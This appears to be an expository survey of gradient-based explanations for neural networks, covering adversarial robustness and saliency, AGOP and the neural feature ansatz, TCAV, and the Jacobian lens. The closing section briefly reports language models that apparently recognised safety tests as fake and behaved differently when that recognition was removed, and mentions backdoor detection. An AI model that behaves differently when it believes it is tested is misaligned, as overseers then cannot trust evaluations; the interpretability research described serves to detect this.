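Shah and colleagues found in both their DiffROAR and BlockMNIST tests that gradients marked the informative pixels more reliably in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. Training against larger perturbations raised the DiffROAR score further. People can also recognise objects in the gradients of adversarially trained networks. Explanations for this differ on whether a clear gradient map is evidence about the network or about its training images.

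### Outlines instead of noise

Adversarial training minimises the average, over the training data, of

max L(x + δ, y), taken over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the training loss and y the correct class. At each step the computer searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared robust networks with ordinary ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into a few broad classes. They displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, only rescaling it and clipping extreme values. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' traced edges and other features that a person would notice.

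They also changed pictures along the gradient by much more than the perturbations used in training. With a robust network, the picture took on features of another class and could often pass for a member of that class. With an ordinary network, it became a noisier version of the original.

Their explanation was that people do not notice such small perturbations, so a network that ignores them should be closer to human vision. They called the experiments exploratory. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about robust networks matching human perception rest mostly on visualisations.

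### The distance to the boundary of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, one can derive a link between robustness and how the gradient looks. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) defines the robustness at an input x as the length of the smallest change to x that alters the predicted class.

Let f(x) = w·x, with the class given by the sign of f. A change e can reverse the sign only if w·e outweighs w·x. For a given length, w·e is largest when e points along w, where it equals ‖e‖·‖w‖. The distance to the boundary is therefore

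ρ(x) = |w·x| / ‖w‖.

Since w·x = ‖w‖·‖x‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x, this becomes

ρ(x) = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|.

The linear classifier f(x) = w·x has gradient w, so among pictures of equal length, it is most robust on those that most resemble its gradient. Etmann and colleagues call |x·∇f| / ‖∇f‖ the alignment, which for this classifier equals the robustness, meaning the distance from x to the decision boundary. At x = (3, 4), for example, weights of (3, 4) give a distance of 5, weights of (1, 0) give 3, and weights of (4, −3) give 0. Weights of (−3, −4) also give 5 because alignment ignores the sign, so a gradient that looks like a photographic negative of the picture counts as perfectly aligned.

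A constant term breaks the equality. With f(x) = w·x + b, the distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which can exceed the alignment by up to |b| / ‖w‖.

### How much of this holds for deep networks

With several classes, the relevant boundary is the one with the nearest rival class. Let g be the gradient of the predicted class's score minus the gradient of the rival's score, and let β be the difference between the constants that these gradients omit. If a ReLU network stayed linear all the way to the boundary, its robustness would satisfy

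ρ(x) ≤ |x·g| / ‖g‖ + |β| / ‖g‖.

Without bias terms β is zero, and the equality returns. With them, a robust network needs either an aligned gradient or a large constant.

Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks they had made robust by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient, rather than by adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose at first and then levelled off.

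Within a single network, the MNIST pictures with the greatest robustness also had the greatest alignment, but on ImageNet the two had no visible correlation. The linear derivation may therefore help explain why robust networks have clearer maps on average, but it does not explain any particular photograph's map.

The researchers suspected that the penalty also made the ImageNet networks more linear. In support of this, the alignment term's share of the bound rose from below 0.55 in the least robust network to almost 0.85 in the most robust.

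They also warned against equating alignment with interpretability. For instance, black pixels have value zero, so anything the gradient marks on a black background has no effect on x·∇f. Resemblance to the picture also doesn't show that a map explains the network, since guided backpropagation produces maps that resemble the picture even when the weights are random.

### What a classifier gives up to become robust

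Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust networks learn fundamentally different features from standard networks, and they prove this for a dataset they constructed. The class y is +1 or −1. One input, x1, equals y 95% of the time. Many other inputs each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak inputs and η = 0.03. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. But an adversary who may shift every input by 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03y, making the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. A shift of 0.06 hardly affects x1, so a classifier that uses only x1 keeps its accuracy of 95%.

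No classifier here can be highly accurate both on unperturbed data and against this adversary. One with 99% accuracy on unperturbed data has at most 19% against the adversary. Each gradient is correct for its own classifier, but the accurate classifier's gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 inputs, while the robust classifier's is concentrated on one.

The two-sensor example from the discussion of filters and patterns shows a similar change. In that example, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, and the weights (1, −1) recover the signal s perfectly. Every input lies 0.71 from this classifier's boundary, so a perturbation of length 0.8 can always change its answer. A classifier with weights (1, 0) is right on 84% of unperturbed inputs, but it stays right on 58% of them under any perturbation of that length. Its gradient, (1, 0), is also the activation pattern, which shows where the signal is.

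If two classes are equally common, the linear classifier that puts the data furthest on the correct side of its boundary, on average, has weights proportional to E[y·x], the covariance of each input with the class. Haufe and colleagues found that a least-squares classifier's activation pattern is proportional to the same covariance. Robust training may therefore make gradients look like objects partly by turning filters into patterns. But the calculation covers only linear classifiers, and adversarial training minimises a worst-case loss rather than maximising an average distance.

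Robust training can also remove feature leakage. Shah and colleagues studied an ordinary network that added up five coordinates, only one of which held a signal of +1 or −1. An adversary who shifts each coordinate by 0.35 can change the sum by 1.75, enough to reverse its sign. When they trained the same kind of network against such shifts, its gradient marked only the coordinate with the signal.

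One function that would behave this way is

f(x) = Σ_i [relu(x_i − 0.5) − relu(−x_i − 0.5)].

At (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) the score is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). After any allowed shift, the first coordinate is still at least 0.65 and the others are too small to affect the score, so the score stays positive. This function and the sum both classify every unperturbed example correctly. They differ only on inputs outside the data, which is enough to give them different gradients.

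### Adding the same function to every class score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised an objection to all maps made from class scores. Add any function g(x) to every score:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k).

The factor exp(g) cancels, so every probability stays the same, but the gradient of every class score shifts by ∇g. For example, if g(x) = v·x and v is a picture of a teapot, that picture is added to the gradient of every class score. A clear score gradient therefore need not reflect how the network distinguishes the classes.

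*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. After a deliberate alteration, Grad-CAM heatmaps based on the scores highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change.

Nobody would add such a function by accident, but training for classification does not rule one out. The objection does not apply to gradients of probabilities, of the loss, or of the difference between two scores, so it cannot explain away the pictures that Tsipras and colleagues made from loss gradients. Shah and colleagues got the same DiffROAR results with loss gradients as with score gradients.

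Loss gradients have a different weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a ripple such as 0.001·sin(10,000·x1) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 10. This weakness is less serious, because the ripple is part of the model and the derivative describes it correctly. But it means that two networks with almost identical outputs can have very different gradient maps.

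### A density model inside the classifier

If nothing forces score gradients to look like anything, it is puzzling that they show any structure at all. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that a classifier contains an implicit model of how probable each picture is. One can read

p(x, c) = exp(S_c(x)) / Z

as the joint probability density of picture x and class c, where Z is a constant that makes the total 1. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax probabilities. Since Z does not depend on x,

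∇S_c(x) = ∇ log p(x | c).

On this reading, the gradient of the "dog" score points towards pictures that are more probable under the model's implicit density for pictures of dogs. Adding g to every score changes this density but not the class probabilities for each picture. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that gradients look structured when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of pictures.

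They tested it by training four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which adds to the loss an estimate of

trace(∇²S_c) + ½‖∇S_c‖².

Minimising the average of this expression over the data brings ∇S_c closer to the gradient of the true log density, even though that density is unknown. Another version of the training increased the trace instead, to make the density model worse. A third simply penalised the length of the gradient. As a test of each density model, a separate network classified the pictures produced by following the score gradients from random starting pictures.

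| Training | Test accuracy | Generated pictures recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Worsened density model | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The network trained with score matching and the one trained with the gradient penalty also had the clearest gradients, and the network with the worsened density model had the noisiest. Replacing the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the average colour reduced accuracy least in the same two networks.

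This fits the hypothesis, but it does not separate the effect of the density model from that of smoothness. The score-matching formula contains a gradient penalty, and that penalty alone, which is not designed to model the data, produced more recognisable pictures. The researchers were surprised by this and left the explanation to later work.

They also concluded that score gradients capture the implicit density rather than the classifier one wants to understand, and advised against using them. That goes too far, because a score gradient contains both a part common to all classes and a part specific to one class. The classifier tells classes apart by the differences between their densities, and subtracting the average gradient over all classes removes any common part.

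### Gradients that stay close to natural pictures

A related explanation relies only on directions, without a density model. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and researchers widely believe that natural pictures lie near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The tangent space at a picture consists of the small changes that keep it on this surface, such as slightly thickening a stroke.

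Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, proposed that a map is more structured and explanatory the more of it lies in the tangent space. For a map E, they computed

‖projection of E onto the tangent space‖ / ‖E‖.

They found the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and rebuilds it. Their smallest digits had 1,024 pixels but ten dimensions of variation, so a random map would score about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

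The plain gradient scored better than random on all six datasets, but worse than gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Adversarial training raised the plain gradient's score on every dataset. In ordinary training, the score fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

A high score is still weak evidence that a map explains the network. Bordt and colleagues note that even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured. Gradient times input also gets some of its structure from multiplying by the picture.

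Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connected the manifold to robustness. They call a model off-manifold robust if it responds less to changes that leave the manifold than to changes that stay on it. For a small random change u, the output changes by about ∇f·u. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, then

(average squared response to the off-manifold part of u) / (average squared response to u) = ‖off-manifold part of ∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖².

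If the left side is small, the right side is also small, and the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold. The two properties are therefore equivalent for tiny perturbations.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions equally, so it is less obvious why it would favour one kind of direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can lose sensitivity off the manifold without performing any worse. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this.

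Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the argument. They trained ResNet-18 networks with a gradient penalty, random noise or adversarial examples, each at many strengths. As the strength increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. At higher strengths, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

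They also compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, a network trained to generate pictures. The similarity was greatest at an intermediate level of robustness and declined as the networks became excessively robust. This result is more informative than the earlier pictures of outlines because it predicts when more robustness makes the gradient maps worse.

Their theorem about the best possible classifier is less convincing. They divide each picture into a signal and a distractor that is, on its own, independent of the class, and state that the best classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor. But the second sensor in the two-sensor example fits this definition of a distractor, and the best classifier gives it a large negative weight. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, for example that the distractor does not help remove noise from the signal. They make a similar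 mistake for linear models when they argue that an input uncorrelated with the label should get zero weight.

### Training for stable saliency maps

Clear outlines do not guarantee that a map stays the same from one picture to a nearly identical one. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analysed this for a model with a single smooth unit, f(x) = H(w·x). Its gradient is H′(w·x)·w, and between two inputs x and x′ it changes by at most

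max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

Maps are therefore more stable if the weights are small and the unit's slope changes gradually. The bound does not cover ReLUs, whose slope jumps at zero.

They trained some networks in the ordinary way, some adversarially, and some adversarially with an extra block that blurs the intermediate values after an early layer and adds the result back. The table shows plain gradient maps for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Sparsity is higher when fewer pixels account for most of the map. Instability compares the change in a map with the change in the network's output, and lower is better.

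| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, accuracy under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
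| ImageNette, sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette, instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable when random noise was added to the image, but less stable relative to the output. The lower relative stability may partly come from how it is measured, because a robust network's output changes less, so even a small change in the map looks large by comparison. Blurring clearly reduced this instability on ImageNette and Fashion MNIST, but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, the instability remained higher than the ordinary network's.

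Participants in a 65-person study rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. That is useful for designing displays, but the participants' trust does not show that the maps are right. Accuracy on ImageNette also fell by about 30 percentage points, for only a small gain in sparsity.

### The same features or different ones

These results could mean that robust training removes noise and reveals features that ordinary networks also use. The best support comes from a second test by Srinivas and Fleuret. They took gradients from each of their four networks, removed the pixels with the smallest gradient values, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy on the resulting images. The gradients of the score-matched and penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels it could do without.

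This suggests that the networks rely on overlapping parts of the picture. But if the ordinary network relies on the object at all, any map that marks the object would do well in this test, even one drawn by hand. The test is therefore little evidence of which features of the object each network uses.

The evidence that robust training produces a network with different features is stronger. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, a robust classifier cannot rely on the inputs that make the ordinary one accurate. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Bhusal and colleagues misclassified about 10% more of the test pictures than the ordinary one. Adversarial training would not have caused these extra errors if it had only made the gradient less noisy.

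Two networks can also use the same evidence on real pictures and still differ. On BlockMNIST, ordinary and robust networks were equally accurate and both relied on the digit, but they differed in how they would respond to changes in the other block. Each network's gradient could accurately reflect its own response to those changes.

A robust network's map is therefore evidence only about that network. A hospital that uses an ordinary classifier cannot explain that classifier's decisions with clearer maps from a robust version. It could use the robust version for the diagnoses as well, but that version would make more mistakes on unperturbed scans.

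## Whether gradients can describe what a network has learned

Even an accurate gradient map captures very little of what a network has learned. It describes the network's response only near one picture, and only in terms of individual pixels. If the map for a picture of a zebra is bright along the animal's flank, the network may be responding to the stripes, to the contrast between black and white, or to the outline of the body, and the derivatives for single pixels do not show which.

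Gradients are also limited because they depend only on the function that a network computes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient at every possible input, even if their hidden units do different things.

### Two networks with the same function

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, build the product of two inputs from hidden units that each square a weighted sum. Up to a constant factor, their construction is

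A(x) = ½(x1 + x2)² − ½x1² − ½x2².

Two units of a different kind are enough for the same job:

B(x) = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)².

Both networks compute x1·x2 at every input, so both have the gradient (x2, x1). They therefore cannot be distinguished by any number of input gradients, even though network A has units for each input alone and network B instead has a unit for the difference between the inputs.

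The chain rule shows where the difference disappears. The derivative with respect to input x_i is a sum over the hidden units h_j,

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂f/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i),

and in a deeper network it is a sum over every path from the input to the output. Terms with opposite signs cancel. At the input (1, 0), the units contribute as follows:

| Network | Hidden unit | Contribution to the gradient at (1, 0) |
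| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (x1 + x2)² | (1, 1) |
| A | x1² | (−1, 0) |
| A | x2² | (0, 0) |
| B | (x1 + x2)² | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B | (x1 − x2)² | (−0.5, 0.5) |

The contributions add up to (0, 1) in both networks. A saliency map would correctly show that x1 has no effect on the output, but it would not show that two units in each network respond to x1 and cancel each other out.

Whether gradients can describe what a network has learned depends on what "learned" means. If it means the function the network computes, gradients describe it almost completely, because the gradients at all inputs determine the function up to a constant. Sundararajan and colleagues even required attributions to be the same for any two networks that compute the same function. But editing a network, or finding out how it reaches its answers, requires measurements from inside it.

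### The average gradient outer product

Averaging removes the dependence on a single input, provided that the average keeps what the individual gradients contain. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a function f over n data points is the matrix

G = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x_k) ∇f(x_k)ᵀ.

The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the derivatives with respect to x_i and x_j. The diagonal is therefore the squared sensitivity map. For a network with several outputs, one adds up the matrices of the individual outputs.

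One example is f = x1·x2, where every input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability and only x1 and x2 are relevant. The gradient is (x2, x1, 0, ..., 0). As with the product of two brain regions in the simulation by Rasmussen and colleagues, its signed average is zero, while its average square is 1 for both relevant inputs. The AGOP entry for x1 and x2 is the average of x1·x2, which is 0. The matrix therefore has ones on the diagonal for the two relevant inputs and zeros everywhere else.

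The off-diagonal entries add information to the squared map. For f = x1 + x2, the gradient is always (1, 1), so all four entries for x1 and x2 are 1. The squared map is the same as before, but the matrix shows that the two inputs act together, and that raising one while lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give the general rule that, for any direction z, zᵀGz is the average squared derivative along z. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which small changes affect the output most.

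Feature leakage is not a problem when gradients are used to describe what a network has learned. In the network of Shah and colleagues that added up five coordinates, the gradient at one input marked all five places where evidence could appear. The gradient correctly showed what the network had learned to detect, even though it was misleading about that particular input.

However, the AGOP shows which directions affect the output, but not how the output depends on them. The function (x1² + x2²)/2 has the gradient (x1, x2), so its AGOP in the example is identical to that of x1·x2. But this function equals 1 at every data point, so it cannot distinguish the classes.

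The AGOP is also as vulnerable to small, fast ripples in the function as the loss gradients that Srinivas and Fleuret discussed. In an example from Tansley and colleagues, adding the ripple 0.1·cos(100·x1) to the function x2 raises the AGOP's entry for x1 from 0 to about 50, while the entry for x2 stays at 1.

### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that trained networks store the AGOP in their weights. (*Science* published a later version in 2024.) If W is the weight matrix of a layer, they call WᵀW its neural feature matrix. It measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction of its input, since zᵀWᵀWz is the squared length of Wz. Their proposal, the neural feature ansatz, is that in a trained network

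WᵀW ∝ G,

where G is the AGOP with respect to the input of that layer. Later versions allow a power of G, often the square root. In other words, training makes each layer amplify the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

If the ansatz holds, gradients do give information about the weights. This does not contradict the argument from networks A and B, because many sets of weights can compute the same function, but training may reach only some of them.

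Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. They subtracted the starting weights before comparing the two matrices, so the correlation reflects what training had changed. Its median was above 0.85. For the first layer of networks that classified photographs of faces, the correlation was at least 0.97 on four tasks.

The most useful example for interpretation is a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonal of the AGOP was unexpectedly bright at the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. Replacing the eye area where the diagonal was bright lowered accuracy by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. Lipstick and eye make-up probably appear together in the photographs.

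This is better evidence than most saliency maps have, because the researchers had not planted the cue and they confirmed it by changing the pictures. But it is a single case, and it suits the method because eyes are in roughly the same place in every portrait. Averaging over pixel positions would blur a cue that appears in different places, such as a watermark.

They also kept only the 2% of pixels that the first layer's feature matrix ranked highest, retrained networks on these pixels, and found that accuracy consistently rose. Unlike Hooker and colleagues, they used the same mask for every picture in a task, so the mask's shape could not reveal the class. The result shows that the selected pixels are informative, but it does not show how the original network used them.

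### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan and colleagues then used the AGOP to give kernel methods an ability they normally lack. An ordinary kernel treats all inputs as equally relevant when it measures similarity. Their recursive feature machine (RFM) learns which directions should count:

1. Start with a matrix M equal to the identity, so that all inputs count equally.
2. Fit a kernel regression in which the similarity of x and z is exp(−γ·√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))), where γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance.
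3. Compute the gradient of the fitted function at every training point, and from these the AGOP.
4. Replace M with the AGOP or a power of it, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the predictor that does best on separate validation data, as *DANCE* (2026), a recent application, describes.

In the x1·x2 example, a perfect M would have ones for x1 and x2 and zeros elsewhere. Two points that differ only in irrelevant inputs would then be at distance zero, so the regression would have only four cases to learn.

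On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same kind of kernel without feature learning and 79.37% for neural networks. On 12 face classification tasks, the main direction in M had a correlation above 0.99 with the main direction in the first layer of a trained network.

That agreement shows that the AGOP captures something important about these tasks. It is weaker evidence about how any particular network works internally, since a kernel method with no hidden layers produces the same direction.

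The procedure can also find inputs that matter only in combination. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained RFMs on data with 50 input variables, where the label depended on the sign of the product of two, three or four of them. The resulting matrices picked out those variables. Combinations of four required 50,000 training examples, compared with 500 for pairs.

Whether the first round already finds the right directions depends on the problem. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that it does for a class of functions that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, even though the first fit captures mainly the simplest part of the function. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves that in another setting, the share of the AGOP along a set of target directions shrinks to zero. Averaging over unlimited fresh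 inputs does not help there, because the fitted predictor barely responds to those directions.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a linear version of the method, the error in the feature matrix at every round is proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d the dimension. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data.

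### Proofs and counterexamples for the ansatz

The original proofs of the ansatz cover restricted cases, such as training on a single example from first-layer weights of zero. Tansley and colleagues proved it for linear networks of any depth, in which each layer only multiplies by a matrix. With two layers the proof takes two lines. The gradient is the same everywhere, so G = W1ᵀW2ᵀW2W1. If the layers start out balanced, meaning that W2ᵀW2 = W1W1ᵀ, idealised training keeps them balanced, and substituting gives

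G = W1ᵀ(W1W1ᵀ)W1 = (W1ᵀW1)².

So W1ᵀW1 is the square root of the AGOP. With L layers it is the L-th root, which means the right power depends on the architecture. If training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the layers become balanced over time whatever their initial weights.

The same researchers found a counterexample for nonlinear networks, the function relu(x1) + relu(x2). If each input is independently positive or negative with equal probability, the AGOP for (x1, x2) has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it. The natural network for this function has one hidden unit per input, so WᵀW is the identity matrix, which is not proportional to any power of the AGOP.

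They then added a third hidden unit that responds to x1 + x2 but has an output weight of zero, so it changes neither the function nor the AGOP. But WᵀW now has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, which makes it exactly proportional to the AGOP. Whether the ansatz holds must therefore depend on how training selects among networks that compute the same function.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived a relation that must hold once training has converged with weight decay of strength λ. At that point the derivative of the penalised loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying it by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

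WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ_k ∇_h ℓ_k · h_kᵀ,

where h_k is the layer's input for example k and ∇_h ℓ_k is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. The diagonal multiplies each input by a loss gradient. For the first layer and squared error, it is the same expression, up to a constant, as the first-order saliency of Mørch and colleagues from 1995. In a fully converged network, that saliency is thus proportional to the sum of the squared first-layer weights on each input.

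On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this relation generally matched the weights of converged networks better than the AGOP did, but was a poor match during most of training.

They also constructed a case in which the AGOP and the weights almost completely disagree. The correct output is 0.02·x1·x2 + x3·x4, and nearly every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient there is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP emphasizes x1 and x2. But the network also has to fit the rare inputs on which x3 and x4 matter, and this requires larger weights because x3·x4 has a larger coefficient. After training, the cosine similarity between the AGOP and WᵀW was below 0.068, where 1 is a perfect match.

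The data are artificial, but the same thing could happen to a medical classifier that has learned to recognise a rare disease. An AGOP computed on ordinary patients would hardly show what the classifier had learned about the disease. The AGOP describes sensitivity only on the inputs it averages over, so it leaves out anything the network has learned for other inputs.

### Derivatives along a concept

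The AGOP of the whole network is still written in pixels. Kim and colleagues moved the derivative to a hidden layer in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one hidden layer.
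3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weight vector v, which points towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each picture of a zebra, compute the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the hidden activations, and multiply it by v to get the derivative in that direction.

A positive result means that a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The method, known as TCAV, computes the share of zebra pictures with a positive result.

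This method can answer questions that no pixel map can, such as whether the concept "glass" or the concept "paper" mattered more (an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). The result also covers a whole class rather than one picture. However, someone has to think of the concept first, so the method is of little use for cues that nobody suspects. It also assumes that the layer represents the concept along a single direction and that the linear classifier has found that direction.

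Haufe and colleagues' objection applies to the concept classifier, because v is a filter. Suppose two hidden units behave like the two sensors, with activations h1 = s + d and h2 = d, where s is now the concept. The best classifier again has the weights v = (1, −1). If the class score is −h2, it depends only on the disturbance d. Its gradient is (0, −1), so its derivative along v is 1 for every picture. The TCAV score would therefore be 100%, as if the concept always raised the class score. Using the activation pattern (1, 0) instead of v would give the correct derivative of zero.

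### Splitting the gradient by hidden unit

One can also keep the terms of the chain rule separate instead of adding them up. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CODEC. For networks A and B, CODEC would recover the rows of the table above, which differ although their sums are equal.

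For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed how much each hidden unit of ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score, using Integrated Gradients on the hidden layer rather than the pixels. They added up the contributions within each channel, the set of units that apply the same kernel at different positions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few components, to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together, which they call modes.

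The results show that opposite contributions are common in a real network. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this correlation was much weaker in later layers. A strongly active channel can also lower the class score, which its activation alone would not reveal.

The modes were tested by removing channels. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that ranked highest in the two most relevant modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Choosing channels by their contributions worked better than choosing them by their activations. These results are direct evidence that the network uses these channels. A pixel map can't be tested in this way because it has no comparable components to remove.

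CODEC can also restrict the backward pass for a picture to the channels of one mode and multiply the result by the pixel values. Two modes for violins marked features such as shiny wood and hands in pictures from several classes. A person must still use judgement to name these features.

The method assumes that channels are sensible units and that a few groups of them account for most of the network's behaviour. Like Integrated Gradients, it also depends on the choice of baseline. Melander and colleagues built their modes from positive contributions only, so these leave out the channels' opposing effects. Removing channels worked less well in a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

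### Averaged derivatives inside language models

A language model is a classifier over its vocabulary. At each position in a text, it computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. One can therefore differentiate a token's score with respect to the model's internal activations.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, did this in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At every position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which each layer updates. A fixed matrix W_U converts the final vector into token scores. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

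1. Choose a layer, and compute the derivatives of the final vector with respect to that layer's vector, at the same position and all later ones. These form a matrix, the Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply J by W_U. Each row of W_U·J belongs to one token, and is a direction in the layer's activations.
4. To read an activation h, compute J·h, apply the model's usual normalisation and W_U, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

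Apart from the normalisation, each row is the signed average gradient of one token's score. To read an activation, the method multiplies it by this average, much as gradient times input does with pixels. An earlier method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the hidden vector, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer.

The lens produces a list of words, which is far easier to read than a map of derivatives. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a Claude model to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" during the count, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. They also trained two models to misbehave, and the lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias" in one and "secretly" and "trick" in the other.

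A high score for "panic" means that, on average, the activation raises the score of that token, now or later. This does not by itself show that the model represents anything like panic.

Signed averages also cancel, as they did for x1·x2. Gurnee and colleagues want this to happen, because the Jacobian for one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with the use it makes of the concept in that prompt. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out what the averaging keeps. The strength of J's response to a direction equals the product of three quantities:

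- the average size of the direction's effect on the final vector
- how consistent the effect is across later positions, from 0 to 1
- how consistent it is across contexts, from 0 to 1

A direction with a large effect that reverses between contexts therefore disappears from the lens. A phrase such as "today is opposite day" could cause such a reversal. A concept's absence from the lens is thus only weak evidence that the model isn't using it. An AGOP at the same layer would keep a direction whose effect reverses, but it would lose the sign of the effect, so it would not show which tokens the direction makes more likely.

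Ostrow and colleagues also warn that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. In four open models, the average Jacobian's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, were visibly different from those of the Jacobians for individual prompts.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the test. Removing the directions for these words could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not shown before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts the lens's usefulness for such interventions as an advantage over the logit lens.

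Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. They also report that its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers and mainly shows the next token in the last few.

Other researchers soon used the lens for new purposes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations by rebuilding it from a few token directions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares a model before and after further training to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. It notes that earlier analyses of misbehaving models used prompts that bring out the behaviour, which an auditor looking for a backdoor usually doesn't have.
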